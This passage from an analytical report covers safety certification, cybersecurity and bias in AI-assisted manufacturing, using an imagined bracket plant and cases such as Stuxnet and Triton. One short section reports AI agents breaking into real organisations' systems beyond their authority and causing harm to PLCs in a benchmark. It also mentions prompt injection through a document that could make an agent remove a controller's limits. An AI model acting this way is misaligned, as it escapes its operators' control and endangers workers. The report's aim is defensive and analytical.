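The formula is simple, but someone has to decide which assumed speed suits the cell. The figure of 1.6 m/s is the walking speed in ISO 13855, a standard on placing safety sensors, which uses 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes that a person approaches the robot at no more than 0.8 m/s, given the size of its workspace. With that speed, the imagined plant's distance before allowances would fall from 0.94 m to 0.62 m. This might be enough for someone working at a bench, but not for a visitor who walks in quickly from the corridor.

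Production losses also create pressure to shorten the protective distances. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that standard methods assume a person moves at constant speed, which makes robots stop unnecessarily. Their alternative uses the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and robot during a worst-case stop, and only allows movements that keep this gap safe. Fewer unnecessary stops could also improve safety, because people who lose time to them have a reason to bypass the scanner. But the protection then depends on accurate measurements of acceleration, which somebody also has to check.

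*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones* proposes tracking people with a camera, making heatmaps of where they spend their time and using these to suggest new safety settings. The method still calculates a permissible speed and safety distance for the layout, then compares the new settings with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. This seems like a good way to learn how people use a cell, but a heatmap mostly reflects ordinary days. A technician who climbs in twice a year to free a tray would barely show up on it, so someone who knows the maintenance routine should review any new zones.

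The safe separation distance is much harder to calculate for humanoid robots. An ordinary robot arm can brake and hold its position, but a humanoid has to keep its balance while it stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that its stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. The robot may also walk toward the light curtain meant to protect people from it, so engineers have to add its speed to the person's. The paper uses the worst measured stopping time to bound the distance and limits the robot's route and speed, but it does not claim a certified separation distance. The light curtain and safety PLC can go through established assessments, but no one has yet certified the robot's own reaction to a stop signal.

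### Why learned controllers are hard to certify

To certify a safety function, engineers must show an assessor that it does a specified thing reliably enough. The trip on the imagined oven suits this process well because its specification fits in one sentence (cut the heaters at 210 °C), it has few parts, and a technician can test it by warming the sensor.

The learning controller has no complete specification of this kind. Engineers can tell it to reduce rejects and save energy, but they can't write down the correct temperature for every combination of material, load and weather, which is largely why they need a learning controller.

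A learned controller's behaviour also depends on its training data. Two controllers with identical code may choose different temperatures if one learned from summer batches and the other from winter batches. An assessor who reads every line of the code could still miss a problem in the training data. When engineers retrain the controller on newer batches, it may behave differently in cases it used to handle well, so the old test results are weak evidence of how it will behave now.

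Testing alone can't easily make up for this. Suppose the plant's managers want evidence that the controller makes fewer than one dangerous choice in a million hours. If dangerous choices occur at random at a rate of p per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the managers would need about three million hours without a dangerous choice, or roughly 340 years with one oven. They could simulate thousands of ovens instead, but they would need evidence that the simulation is accurate. After a major update they would have to start again, unless they could show that the old evidence still applied.

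*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a 2024 research workshop, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as still unresolved. It presents the choice of method as a trade-off between systems that reason with explicit rules, which are often easier to understand and verify, and machine learning, which usually handles large problems better. The report adds that academics have techniques for some of the difficulties, but that few are in regular use.

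In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues are less pessimistic. They argue that autonomy doesn't undermine existing safety processes, though engineers need to supplement them with methods for autonomy. The two views are compatible, because an engineer can still list the ways an oven might start a fire even if the evidence about its learned part is incomplete.

### Putting simple limits around the learned part

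Designers usually avoid having to certify the learned component. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of designs called Simplex, in which an advanced controller that is hard to verify may run only while a trusted module can keep the system safe or hand control to a verified fallback. One version works even if nobody can inspect the advanced controller's internals.

In the imagined plant, the PLC could reject any target the learning controller sets outside 170 to 190 °C. If the PLC failed, the trip would still cut the heaters, using its own sensor. Engineers could then update the controller without proving again that it can't overheat the oven. The distillation column in Japan similarly kept its interlocks and emergency shutoff in place while the AI controlled it.

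Limits like these are probably the best reason to think that plants can use learned controllers safely. They also work at runtime, after testing is over. In one case study in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a robot hung from an overhead frame in a simulated warehouse, and a separate monitor checked the robot's distance from a human operator. This kind of check doesn't require any information about why the robot chose its path.

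But a limit only covers the hazards its designers anticipated. Suppose the plant changes to a cheaper resin that gives off flammable vapour above 185 °C (again an illustrative figure). The controller may set the oven to 188 °C, which is within its envelope, so the trip will not activate. The oven may then catch fire even though every automatic protection is working as specified. At the other end of the range, 171 °C might leave some brackets soft inside, and these could pass inspection and then break in a customer's machine. To prevent either outcome, someone has to read the new resin's data sheet and check whether the old limits are still suitable.

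Engineers can also check each change before it reaches the machine. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to production lines that move thin material such as film from one roll to another. If the tension is wrong, the material wrinkles or tears. Agents based on a language model choose and tune the line's controller, but each proposed change must first pass a test in simulation.

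A change must pass all three parts of the test. The torque on the rollers must stay within limits and not change too abruptly. Performance must improve over the current settings. The error in tension or speed must also stay below a threshold, even if the simulation's physical values are somewhat wrong. If a change fails, the agent has to revise it. When adjusting the controller can't restore performance, the design calls for a maintenance alert so people can look for a worn bearing or a faulty sensor.

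Li and colleagues deliberately gave the test simulation inaccurate values, including a friction coefficient of 10 when the "real" system had 15. After two rounds of changes, the average tension error fell from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a conventional predictive controller. In a second exercise, where the line suddenly sped up, three rounds reduced the error from 1.67 to 0.29, compared with 1.01 for the predictive controller.

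These are good results for tuning, but weak evidence of safety. The paper's abstract refers to a "lab-scale" system, but the "real" line in the tests was another simulation, and Li and colleagues leave physical hardware for future work. A simulation can also leave out the same faults as the agent it is checking. If neither models a slipping belt, a change could pass all three parts of the test and still tear the film. In another case study from *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, on a robot arm for capturing space debris, tests on a physical rig exposed hardware limitations that had not appeared in simulation.

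*ADMITBench* instead checks the proposed action separately from the diagnosis behind it. An AI adviser could correctly identify a cooling failure in a reactor and still recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late. The framework checks whether the action has good evidence, fits the hazard, follows procedure, stays within the adviser's authority and has acceptable predicted consequences. An action that fails any of these checks is ineligible, however well it scores on the rest. If the evidence is poor, the right answer may be to wait, verify a reading or escalate to a person.

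This rule is sensible because a high average can hide a failed check on an explosion risk. But Misra and colleagues say that a pass is not a safety certificate. The first release covers only two kinds of plant, a chemical reactor and a distillation column, and people have to write and review the engineering judgements behind the checks. If someone writes the wrong temperature limit into the plant's profile, the checks will consistently use that wrong limit.

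### Accidents with industrial robots

Accident records show where these protections fail. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots in 26 years. Of these, 32 were in manufacturing and 34 involved stationary robots. In 32 cases, a robot moving under its own power struck or otherwise made contact with the person.

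At least 24 of the 41 deaths (58.5%) happened during maintenance. The records described the kind of maintenance in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of the 17 the work was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These are mostly small jobs that people do to restart production. In one case, a worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted and crushed him. In another, an injection moulding machine began its cycle while the worker was on top of the robot looking for tools left there after maintenance.

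Maintenance appears in the records of 8 of 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of 22 after that. The descriptions also became more detailed, with the type of robot named in about half of the earlier cases and nine-tenths of the later ones. Some earlier maintenance deaths may therefore not be recorded as such, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that maintenance became more dangerous.

Layne's figures also don't give the risk per hour, because nobody knows how many hours Americans spent maintaining robots over those years. But people usually spend much less time inside a robot's reach than outside it, so if more than half of the deaths happened during maintenance, an hour of that work is probably far more dangerous than an hour of watching the line.

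Nonfatal injuries follow a different pattern from fatal ones. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, only one of which was for a death. About 85% involved no more than a week away from work, and about a fifth came from overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts. Claims from six people who were left permanently unable to work made up about half of the total cost.

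Annual claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology may have helped, which is plausible, especially if Ohio had more robots by the end. But they counted total claims rather than claims per robot, so they can't say how much safer each robot became. They also classified three-quarters of the claims as "collaborative", a category that includes ordinary applications such as welding and material handling, so that figure doesn't show that the newer robots sold for working beside people are to blame.

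*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined more serious cases, identifying 77 accidents in employers' reports to the US workplace safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers or fracturing bones in the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mostly resulted in broken legs and feet. A scanner that reliably detects a walking person may miss a finger near a gripper, and the study recommends guards and collision avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs.

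### The danger of stepping in

A fence works well against someone who wanders toward a robot by accident, but is much less effective against a technician who has a reason to go inside. CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985), a US public health agency report on an early robot death, made this point about the barrier around the robot. It added that neither the operator nor the other workers seemed to have recognised that a fixed pole in the robot's work area could trap a person against the back of the moving machine.

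The standards address these situations. The new edition of ISO 10218 requires the robot's risk assessment to include reasonably foreseeable misuse, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Part 2, which covers robot cells and applications, has separate clauses on unexpected start-up, unexpected restart, people trapped inside the protected space and the overriding of protective devices (ISO, 2025). But the standard can't ensure that a technician on a night shift cuts the power before retrieving a tray that looks easy to reach.

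For traditional robots, Layne recommends a complete power shutdown and lockout during non-routine work. In a lockout, a technician cuts off the machine's energy and locks the switch so that nobody can turn it back on while someone is inside. This takes time, and the people who clear jams often also have to explain why the line is behind schedule. If clearing a jam took ten seconds and the lockout took ten minutes, for example, a manager who counts only output would give the technician a reason to skip the lockout.

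Even reaching for a safety device can put someone in danger. In one of the Ohio claims, an employee working on an automated guided vehicle reached underneath it for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand. Giving people more opportunities to intervene therefore doesn't automatically make them safer. Their safety depends heavily on whether they can intervene from a screen outside the fence or have to put an arm into the machine.

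This supports a fairly strong argument for full autonomy. If the robot in the imagined plant could pick up its own dropped trays, the operator would have fewer reasons to enter the cell, which could prevent some of the worst accidents, going by Layne's figures. A robot that recovers only some of the time is more worrying. The agents in the simulated factory could retry a failed action harmlessly, but a real arm might stand still for a minute and then try again just as the operator reaches for the tray. An experienced operator may know which movement an older robot will make next, but can't rely on that knowledge with a robot that chooses its own recovery, so locking out the power matters even more.

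## Security when controls or displays cannot be trusted

A technician who has locked out a robot's power is safe from it even if an intruder has taken over its software. The operator of the imagined bracket plant lacks this protection with the oven, because the on-screen temperature reading and the operator's commands travel over the same network. An intruder who controlled the PLC could hold the oven at 205 °C while the screen showed 180 °C. The trip wouldn't act below 210 °C, so the oven could ruin batch after batch while every display looked normal.

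The security argument for keeping people in a plant is based on the possibility that an attacker who controls a machine also controls what it reports. Someone therefore needs evidence from outside the compromised system, and a way to stop the plant or run it without that system. Mo and colleagues list security as a reason for human involvement but don't make this argument, and the best-known attacks on industrial sites give it mixed support.

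### False readings at an enrichment plant

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was malicious software aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) studied the software alongside the plant's design and concluded that Stuxnet had two versions, both meant to damage the centrifuges' rotors.

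The earlier version interfered with the gas pressure while the control room and the alarm software received recorded readings from normal operation, so the readings would not have triggered an alarm. The later version changed the rotors' speed. Any screen that displayed the speed would have kept showing the normal value from before the attack.

An operator who only watched the screens could not have helped in either case, however alert they were. But Langner thinks that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the later attack if they had taken off their ear protection, because a large group of machines slowed almost to a stop and then sped up again. This is good support for the argument, since the sound came straight from the machines and didn't pass through any computer, but it's unclear whether anyone actually heard it.

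Centrifuges at the plant often failed anyway, which would also have made the physical evidence hard to interpret. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials who put the normal failure rate at up to ten percent a year. At that rate, about two of every 1,000 centrifuges would fail each week, so a few extra failures might not stand out. The institute found that a major problem had directly affected at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, around the end of 2009. Langner warns that such problems could have had another cause and that no outsider knows how much damage Stuxnet did.

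### An attack on a safety system

If an intruder falsifies the ordinary controls, a separate safety function should still protect the plant. In 2017, however, attackers used software known as Triton to target the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, which were meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The US government has attributed the software to a Russian state research institute.

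According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers could have caused serious physical damage and deaths if the plant had entered an unsafe condition. The plant shut down automatically and safely because bugs in the attackers' malware, Triton, caused several of the safety controllers to detect an anomaly.

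E&E News reported that the control-room engineers on the weekend shift saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor during the attack. An independent gauge probably wouldn't have helped them, because according to the FBI the anomaly was in the safety controllers, not in the process. The screens may have shown the correct temperatures and pressures.

People apparently missed the intruders at the first attempt. SecurityWeek reported that a US indictment describes two emergency shutdowns. After the first, according to the podcast Malicious Life, specialists took the safety device to their laboratory, found nothing wrong and attributed the shutdown to a glitch. After the August attack, investigators found both the malware and the attackers' presence. Even then, the attackers got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

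In this case, people were important for investigating the shutdown, not for observing the plant. A plant with nobody on the floor could have called in the same investigators, but someone would still have had to think an unexplained shutdown was worth investigating.

The FBI also recommends keeping safety controllers on an isolated network and in locked cabinets, and regularly auditing the physical keys that set their operating mode. It advises displaying an alarm in the control room whenever a key is in the programming position. A remote intruder can't turn a key, but this safeguard still relies on people, because it offers little protection if a technician leaves the key in the wrong position for convenience.

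### Working by hand and stopping altogether

In March 2019, an attack encrypted many computers and servers at the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. Hydro (2019) announced the same day that it had isolated all its plants and was switching to manual operations as far as possible.

This worked surprisingly well in most of the company. Hydro later reported that its bauxite and alumina, primary metal, rolled products and energy businesses produced close to normal amounts, although the manual procedures and workarounds took a lot of labour. Its extruded products business, which presses aluminium into shapes, was affected most. Hydro estimated that the attack cost around 800 million Norwegian kroner in total.

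The figures for extruded products give some idea of how much manual work could achieve. According to Argus' *Hydro to review strategy after 1Q earnings plunge*, that business sold 8% less in the first quarter than a year earlier, and its operating profit fell 19%. The attack came with 13 days of the quarter left. If it caused the whole fall in sales, the business sold less than half its usual amount in those days. This is a rough calculation, since sales could have fallen for other reasons and Hydro blamed the attack only for the drop in earnings.

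The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) fared much worse in 2025. It responded to a cyberattack by shutting down all its global systems (JLR, 2025). Vehicle production stopped in September and restarted in stages from 8 October. The attack cost the company £196 million in the quarter to the end of September, and The Independent's *Jaguar Land Rover losses deepen after crippling cyber attack* (2026) reports a further £64 million in the following quarter. These figures cover only costs that JLR attributed directly to the incident. City AM's *Jaguar Land Rover* reports an estimated cost of around £1.9 billion to the UK as a whole.

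JLR also reported a loss before tax and exceptional items of £485 million for the first of those quarters, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier. US tariffs and the end of older Jaguar models contributed to the loss, so not all of it can be attributed to the attack.

Most of Hydro could keep producing when JLR couldn't, and JLR's reliance on automation may be one reason. *Cyber-Attack Pushes JLR Into £485m Quarterly Loss* (Lidhoo and Thakkar, 2025) reports that the network shutdown left JLR's highly automated production lines out of action. The difference in products may also matter. A smelter makes much the same metal from one hour to the next, but each car on a production line needs particular seats and wiring. Workers can still fit a seat by hand, but they would struggle to track thousands of different orders on paper.

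The two companies' accounts concern lost computer systems, so they provide little evidence about whether people would notice false readings on a screen. They better support the other half of the security argument, that a plant needs people who can run or stop it without its usual computers. People at JLR chose to stop production. That may have been the right decision, but it was extremely expensive, and a company that can't work by hand has few alternatives.

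### What an operator needs in order to help

Suppose the bracket plant fits the oven with a dial thermometer that isn't connected to the network. The operator can now discover that the oven is at 205 °C rather than 180 °C, but only by looking at the dial. An operator who reads it once an hour has a two-in-three chance of doing so during any given 40-minute cure.

A simple circuit with its own temperature sensor and a protected connection to the reported value could do this better, by comparing the two every minute and ringing a bell if they differed. This is a serious objection to the security argument, because the second sensor exposes the false display by being independent, and it doesn't need a person to read it. A plant worried about false readings should probably buy more independent instruments before it hires more people to watch the existing ones.

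People can notice evidence that automated systems miss because nobody thought to measure it. An operator might smell overheated resin or see that the brackets are darker than usual. Operators can also investigate when instruments disagree. If the dial shows 205 °C and the screen shows 180 °C, the dial may have broken, a sensor may have drifted or an intruder may be falsifying the reading. The operator can use another thermometer to find out which reading is wrong.

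But operators will stop investigating if the bell keeps ringing for no reason. If the system made one comparison a minute and one in 10,000 gave a false alarm, the bell would ring falsely about once a week. With one real attack every ten years, there would be roughly 500 false alarms for each real one. When the real attack came, most operators would probably assume that the dial was faulty again.

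The operator also needs a way to stop the oven without going through the compromised system. A stop button on the screen sends a request over the network, where an intruder may be able to block it. A switch wired directly to the heaters' power supply would still work. The two might be equally convenient in normal use, and an operator might not find out which kind the plant has until an attack.

Running the plant by hand is harder than stopping it. The operator could set the oven to 180 °C at a local panel, using a printed recipe, and inspect the brackets by eye. At 20 seconds per bracket, inspecting a load of 60 would take 20 minutes, or half of each 40-minute cure. With the robot out of service, the operator would also have to load and unload the oven and keep the batch records on paper. One person might manage this for a few hours but not for several weeks, especially if they had never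 practised it and had lost the skills.

Hydro's workarounds needed extra labour, but automation is often a way to employ fewer people. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (Blowers, Iribarne and colleagues, 2016) cites a claim that robots could reduce assembly-line staff by up to 90%. A factory that achieved this would have very few people left to take over from the robots, so an emergency plan for manual operation would be of little use.

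### Remote supervisors and deceived operators

Some plants that run without staff at night rely on a supervisor who watches from home. This is much less secure than having an operator beside the oven. The supervisor's phone gets its readings from the plant's network, so it can show the same false temperature as the control-room screen. The supervisor also can't smell the resin or pull a switch on the wall.

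An attacker may be able to use the same connection that lets the supervisor step in. An intruder who steals the supervisor's password could change the oven's target from anywhere. Suppliers often need a connection too. Blowers and colleagues say that service contracts typically include remote troubleshooting, and argue that more automation greatly increases the number of vulnerable paths into a plant.

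A one-way data link would remove much of this danger. The plant could send temperatures and pictures to the supervisor, but the supervisor could not send commands back and could intervene only by phoning someone or driving to the plant. A 30-minute drive would use up most of a cure. The powers that Mo and colleagues want people to have therefore conflict here, and this makes the security argument stronger for having people on site than for having people involved in general.

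Operators on site can still be deceived. If an intruder made the screen show 160 °C when the oven was at 180 °C, a conscientious operator might turn up the heat and cause the damage the attacker wanted. A caller who claimed to work for the oven's supplier might achieve the same thing without touching the network. The more an operator can change, the more an attacker can gain by deceiving them, so it makes sense to let any operator stop the oven immediately but require an independent check before anyone raises its limits.

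People are also poorly suited to watching the network. In 2016, Blowers and colleagues expected control systems to produce more security records than people could process, so they argued that software would have to do the monitoring. Most plants had not yet considered giving AI agents access to their equipment, and the volume of records has presumably grown since. The operator can probably help most by checking the oven and the brackets while software monitors network traffic.

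### What the cyber agencies ask of AI

AI may make industrial controllers easier to attack. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents against real PLCs connected to simulated processes, and the agents caused a sustained harmful effect in 75 of 240 runs (31.3%). Agents can also exceed their authority without an outside attacker, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 when agents under test broke into the systems of real organisations.

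National cyber agencies had already published advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is by nine agencies from seven countries, led by those of the United States and Australia. It is meant for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, but a bracket factory uses much of the same equipment.

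The agencies ask for more caution as AI gets closer to the machinery:

| Use of AI | Example in the imagined plant | What the agencies advise |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending an action | Suggesting that a technician replace the oven's fan | Put the recommendation through the plant's existing process for approving changes |
| Controlling equipment directly | Choosing the oven's temperature | Limit this without a human in the loop, since a problem can grow before operators notice it |
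| Updating control logic | Rewriting the PLC's program | Use safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to create points where a person can intervene |
| Making safety decisions | A language model deciding whether to cut the heaters | Language models "almost certainly should not" do this |

The agencies don't prohibit AI from changing a controller's program, though a stricter rule would have been reasonable. The PLC's limits on the oven's temperature are part of its program, so an agent that can rewrite the program can also remove them. It might do this by mistake, or because an intruder had hidden instructions in a document it read.

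A simpler rule would let AI write a number within a fixed range but never the program that enforces the range. A person would have to use a physical key to install any new program. This would slow down some useful changes, but a plant that makes the same bracket for months doesn't need to reprogram its PLC often.

The agencies also use "human in the loop" loosely, to include people who are only on the loop, such as an operator who steps in when a temperature crosses a threshold. Such oversight is probably unavoidable for fast processes, but a plant could claim to follow the advice while its AI made thousands of changes that nobody approved. CISA and its partners don't define how much direct control by AI is too much, and their advice is voluntary.

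They give more concrete advice on independent evidence, recommending that staff be trained to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors and their own senses. They also want plants to record an AI system's actions under an identity separate from any person's. If the oven's target changed at 3 a.m., an investigator could then see whether the change came from the learning controller's account or the operator's. An intruder might have used either account, but the investigator would know which one to examine first.

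The agencies prefer designs that send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the control network, because this reduces the number of routes into a plant. This suits a system that predicts when a fan will fail, but is harder to apply to a controller that has to change the oven's temperature every few minutes, which would need to run inside the plant or have some route back in. The agencies suggest asking suppliers whether their products can work without continuous internet access, and making sure the operator can switch off the AI features.

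The plant should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. Returning to conventional automation would be fairly easy at the bracket plant, since the PLC could hold the oven at 180 °C without the learning controller. That wouldn't help if an intruder controlled the PLC. Manual control would then require a local panel, a printed recipe and probably a second trained person on each shift, and the company may have automated the line largely to avoid paying for that person.

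## Bias in inspection, purchasing and the management of workers

Bias is the third reason Mo and colleagues give for keeping people involved. In a factory, it means errors that systematically affect some products, suppliers or people more than others. An inspection camera is biased if it wrongly rejects pale brackets twice as often as dark ones, even if its overall error rate is low. A camera that wrongly rejects one good bracket in 20, whatever the bracket looks like, is inaccurate but not biased.

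Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that software for screening job applications needs different requirements from software for inspecting car bodies. This is sensible, since parts don't need to be treated fairly, but inspection results often end up in a supplier's or worker's record, where they can affect people's income. A company that moulds brackets, for example, may lose a contract over rejected parts.

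*Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, 2023) gives four examples of problems that risky AI practices can cause in manufacturing: unfair supplier selection, questionable monitoring of workers, wrong conclusions from models that nobody retrained, and mistaken maintenance predictions that lead to wasted work. It illustrates these and other risks with 22 short cases. The cases explain well how errors arise, but the paper presents no new data, so it can't show how common or large the errors are.

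### How an inspection camera becomes biased

Suppose the imagined plant buys its mouldings from two suppliers, and the second uses a paler resin. The camera's software learned from last year's pictures, when the second supplier had only just started, so 98% of them show dark brackets. (All numbers for the plant are again illustrative.)

Defects are also usually rare in inspection data, as *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (2025) confirms. Most public datasets favour ideal imaging conditions, according to *ISP-AD* (2025), which introduces a dataset of screen-printing defects. Results on those datasets therefore overestimate how well the software would work in a real factory.

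People can also introduce bias when they label the data. In one of Brintrup and colleagues' cases, a company asked operators to record the cause of each disruption on a screen at their workstation. The operators found this time-consuming and usually chose "random stoppage", almost never "operator error". Software that learned from these labels would have misdiagnosed the delays, and the company might have responded by buying more spare tools.

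Inspection software trained mostly on dark brackets can do badly on pale ones and still have a low overall error rate. Suppose it makes mistakes on 5% of dark brackets and 30% of pale ones. If pale brackets make up 2% of the data, its overall error rate is only 5.5%. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well software finds defects. If 1% of parts are defective, software that passes every part is right 99% of the time.

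Engineers can compensate by penalizing missed defects more than false rejections during training. But the software may then reject anything that looks slightly unusual, including good pale brackets.

The software then scores each bracket by how defective it looks, and an engineer chooses the threshold above which the camera rejects it. If good pale brackets tend to score higher than good dark ones, a single threshold will reject more of the good pale ones. Lowering the threshold will catch more defects but may widen the gap between pale and dark brackets. This can happen even if the engineer doesn't know that there are two suppliers.

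*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) proposes testing inspection models under changed conditions and with errors in their training data, which is closer to factory use than the usual tests. This could expose the problem with pale resin, but only if the testers separate the results by resin.

### The inspection arithmetic

A better camera than the one above might catch 95% of defects and wrongly reject 5% of good parts. If it inspects 10,000 parts, of which 1% are defective, it catches 95 of the 100 defective parts and rejects 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms (16%) are real. Most are false because there are 99 times as many good parts as defective ones, not because the camera is biased.

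Now suppose the camera's false rejection rate is twice as high for the second supplier, although both suppliers' parts are equally good:

| | First supplier (dark) | Second supplier (pale) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts inspected | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Defective parts | 100 | 100 |
| Defective parts rejected | 95 | 95 |
| Good parts rejected | 495 | 990 |
| All rejected parts | 590 | 1,085 |
| Rejection rate | 5.9% | 10.9% |
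| Share of rejected parts that are defective | 16% | 9% |

A purchasing manager who compares the rejection rates will think that the second supplier is almost twice as bad as the first. A more careful manager may try to correct for the camera's mistakes, using the 5% false rejection rate that the plant measured on the first supplier's parts. If d is the number of defective parts, the manager would solve:

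0.95d + 0.05 × (10,000 − d) = 1,085

This gives d = 650, so the second supplier appears to have a defect rate of 6.5%, compared with 1% for the first. The correction has made the bias look much worse, because it treats all the extra false rejections as evidence of defects. The camera's error rate is only useful here if the manager knows it separately for each supplier.

### Scoring and choosing suppliers

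Supplier scores can be biased by errors in a company's delivery records. Brintrup and colleagues describe a company whose software flagged deliveries due on Fridays as three days late. The goods had arrived on time, but the warehouse had fewer workers on Fridays and often didn't log deliveries until Monday. If the analysts hadn't noticed, suppliers that delivered on Fridays would have received worse scores because of the company's staffing.

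In another case, the products had a lifecycle of 20 to 25 years, but the purchasing database was only five years old. Older records were in scattered spreadsheets, some of which nobody could access because the people who had organised them had retired. The supplier ratings therefore favoured newer suppliers. A long-serving procurement officer might have remembered how well an older supplier had performed, which is a reason to keep such people involved.

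A model that has worked well for years can also become biased if nobody retrains it. Brintrup and colleagues give the example of software that predicted when a forging machine would need servicing. Its predictions were good until a change of supplier brought a different raw material, which put higher loads on the machine. The software's errors then occurred in work with the new material.

Their train maintenance case is better described as bad data than as bias. A manufacturer wanted to predict wear from metal particles in engine oil, but one engine was leaking and somebody kept topping it up, which diluted the particles. An analyst discovered this by following the train, so this case also needed a person to investigate in person.

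Claims about unfair supplier scoring are much easier to find than measurements of it. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) argues that algorithmic bias is widespread in business analytics and calls for fair treatment of suppliers, but it sets out a research agenda and doesn't measure supplier scores. No one seems to have published error rates by supplier for a scoring system in industrial use.

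The closest measured evidence is about AI agents that make purchases and similar choices. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that searched for items and chose among them. When the better item came from a source the model tended to avoid, and an item that met one requirement fewer came from a source it tended to choose, the models picked the worse item about two-thirds of the time. They almost never did so when the sources were swapped.

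*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found strong source preferences in 12 models from six providers, including when they chose between product sellers. Changing the label on an item to a preferred source made the models choose it more often, so the name itself had an effect. The preferences were strongly correlated across models. If that also holds for industrial suppliers, a manufacturer couldn't rely on a second model to catch the first one's bias, and a supplier that lost out with one customer's agent might lose out with every customer's.

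These were mostly consumer-style choices, whereas an industrial buyer usually has drawings, test certificates and a delivery history. Those records may weaken the preference, since Song and colleagues reduced it by supplying missing information. They also reduced it with a prompt that countered the model's preconceptions. A plant could test its own purchasing agent by giving it the same quotation under different suppliers' names. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic method that generates realistic questions from different kinds of user and measures which brands and countries the model favours in its answers.

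### Monitoring and managing workers

Brintrup and colleagues' cases about workers follow the same pattern as the pale brackets. A company trains software to check that workers follow the correct steps in a manual job, but most of its recordings show men. The software then often flags women's work as incorrect because their bodies differ in size and shape, even when they have followed every step. Similarly, a voice-controlled robot might not understand women or people with regional accents. If a manager used the results to assign tasks, these workers could lose the better jobs.

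Deleting sensitive information doesn't necessarily reduce bias. For example, a company might remove gender from a system that evaluates workers' performance but keep the shift they work. If women there tend to prefer day shifts because of caring responsibilities, the shift still roughly indicates gender. If the company has also deleted gender from its evaluation records, it will have more trouble discovering that women are getting lower scores.

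A rule can also be biased when the measurements are accurate. Brintrup and colleagues cite the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group, on scanners in Amazon warehouses that alerted a manager if a worker exceeded 18 minutes of idle time in a shift. Idle time included using the toilet and getting water. A pregnant worker would probably exceed the limit more often than a colleague who worked equally hard the rest of the time.

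Software for protecting workers' health could have similar problems. According to *Fairness in Machine Learning-based Hand Load Estimation* (2025), more than two dozen commercial systems use AI to assess workers' exposure to risks such as awkward postures. Their algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check whether they underestimate the risk for some groups. Buyers therefore have a reason to ask suppliers for error rates by sex, though the secrecy isn't evidence that any particular product is biased.

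### Detecting people near machines

Bias matters most for safety when a machine uses a camera to detect people. This bias has been measured more than bias in supplier or worker scores, although many of the measurements come from cars.

Detectors seem to have more trouble detecting smaller people. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults on average. The difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Children are rarely in factories, but a technician crouching beside a robot may also take up little of the image. Someone should test that posture in particular, because many deaths involving robots happen during maintenance.

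The evidence on skin tone is more mixed. According to *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), earlier studies of face detection found that systems tended to miss people with dark skin more often, but their results for men and women conflicted. A machine that has to stop for people, however, needs to detect bodies rather than faces. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested a widely used detector, YOLO11, on whole people. The differences between groups were generally small, and the detector did better on darker skin than on lighter skin.

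This result is relevant to factories because one of the systems in *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry* (2025) used a pre-trained model from the same YOLO family to detect people around driverless vehicles in a working warehouse. Some face recognition systems perform worse on dark-skinned people, but this does not mean that such a system must be worse at detecting dark-skinned workers. It should still be tested for this bias in the warehouse, where the lighting and camera angles differ from those in a collection of photographs.

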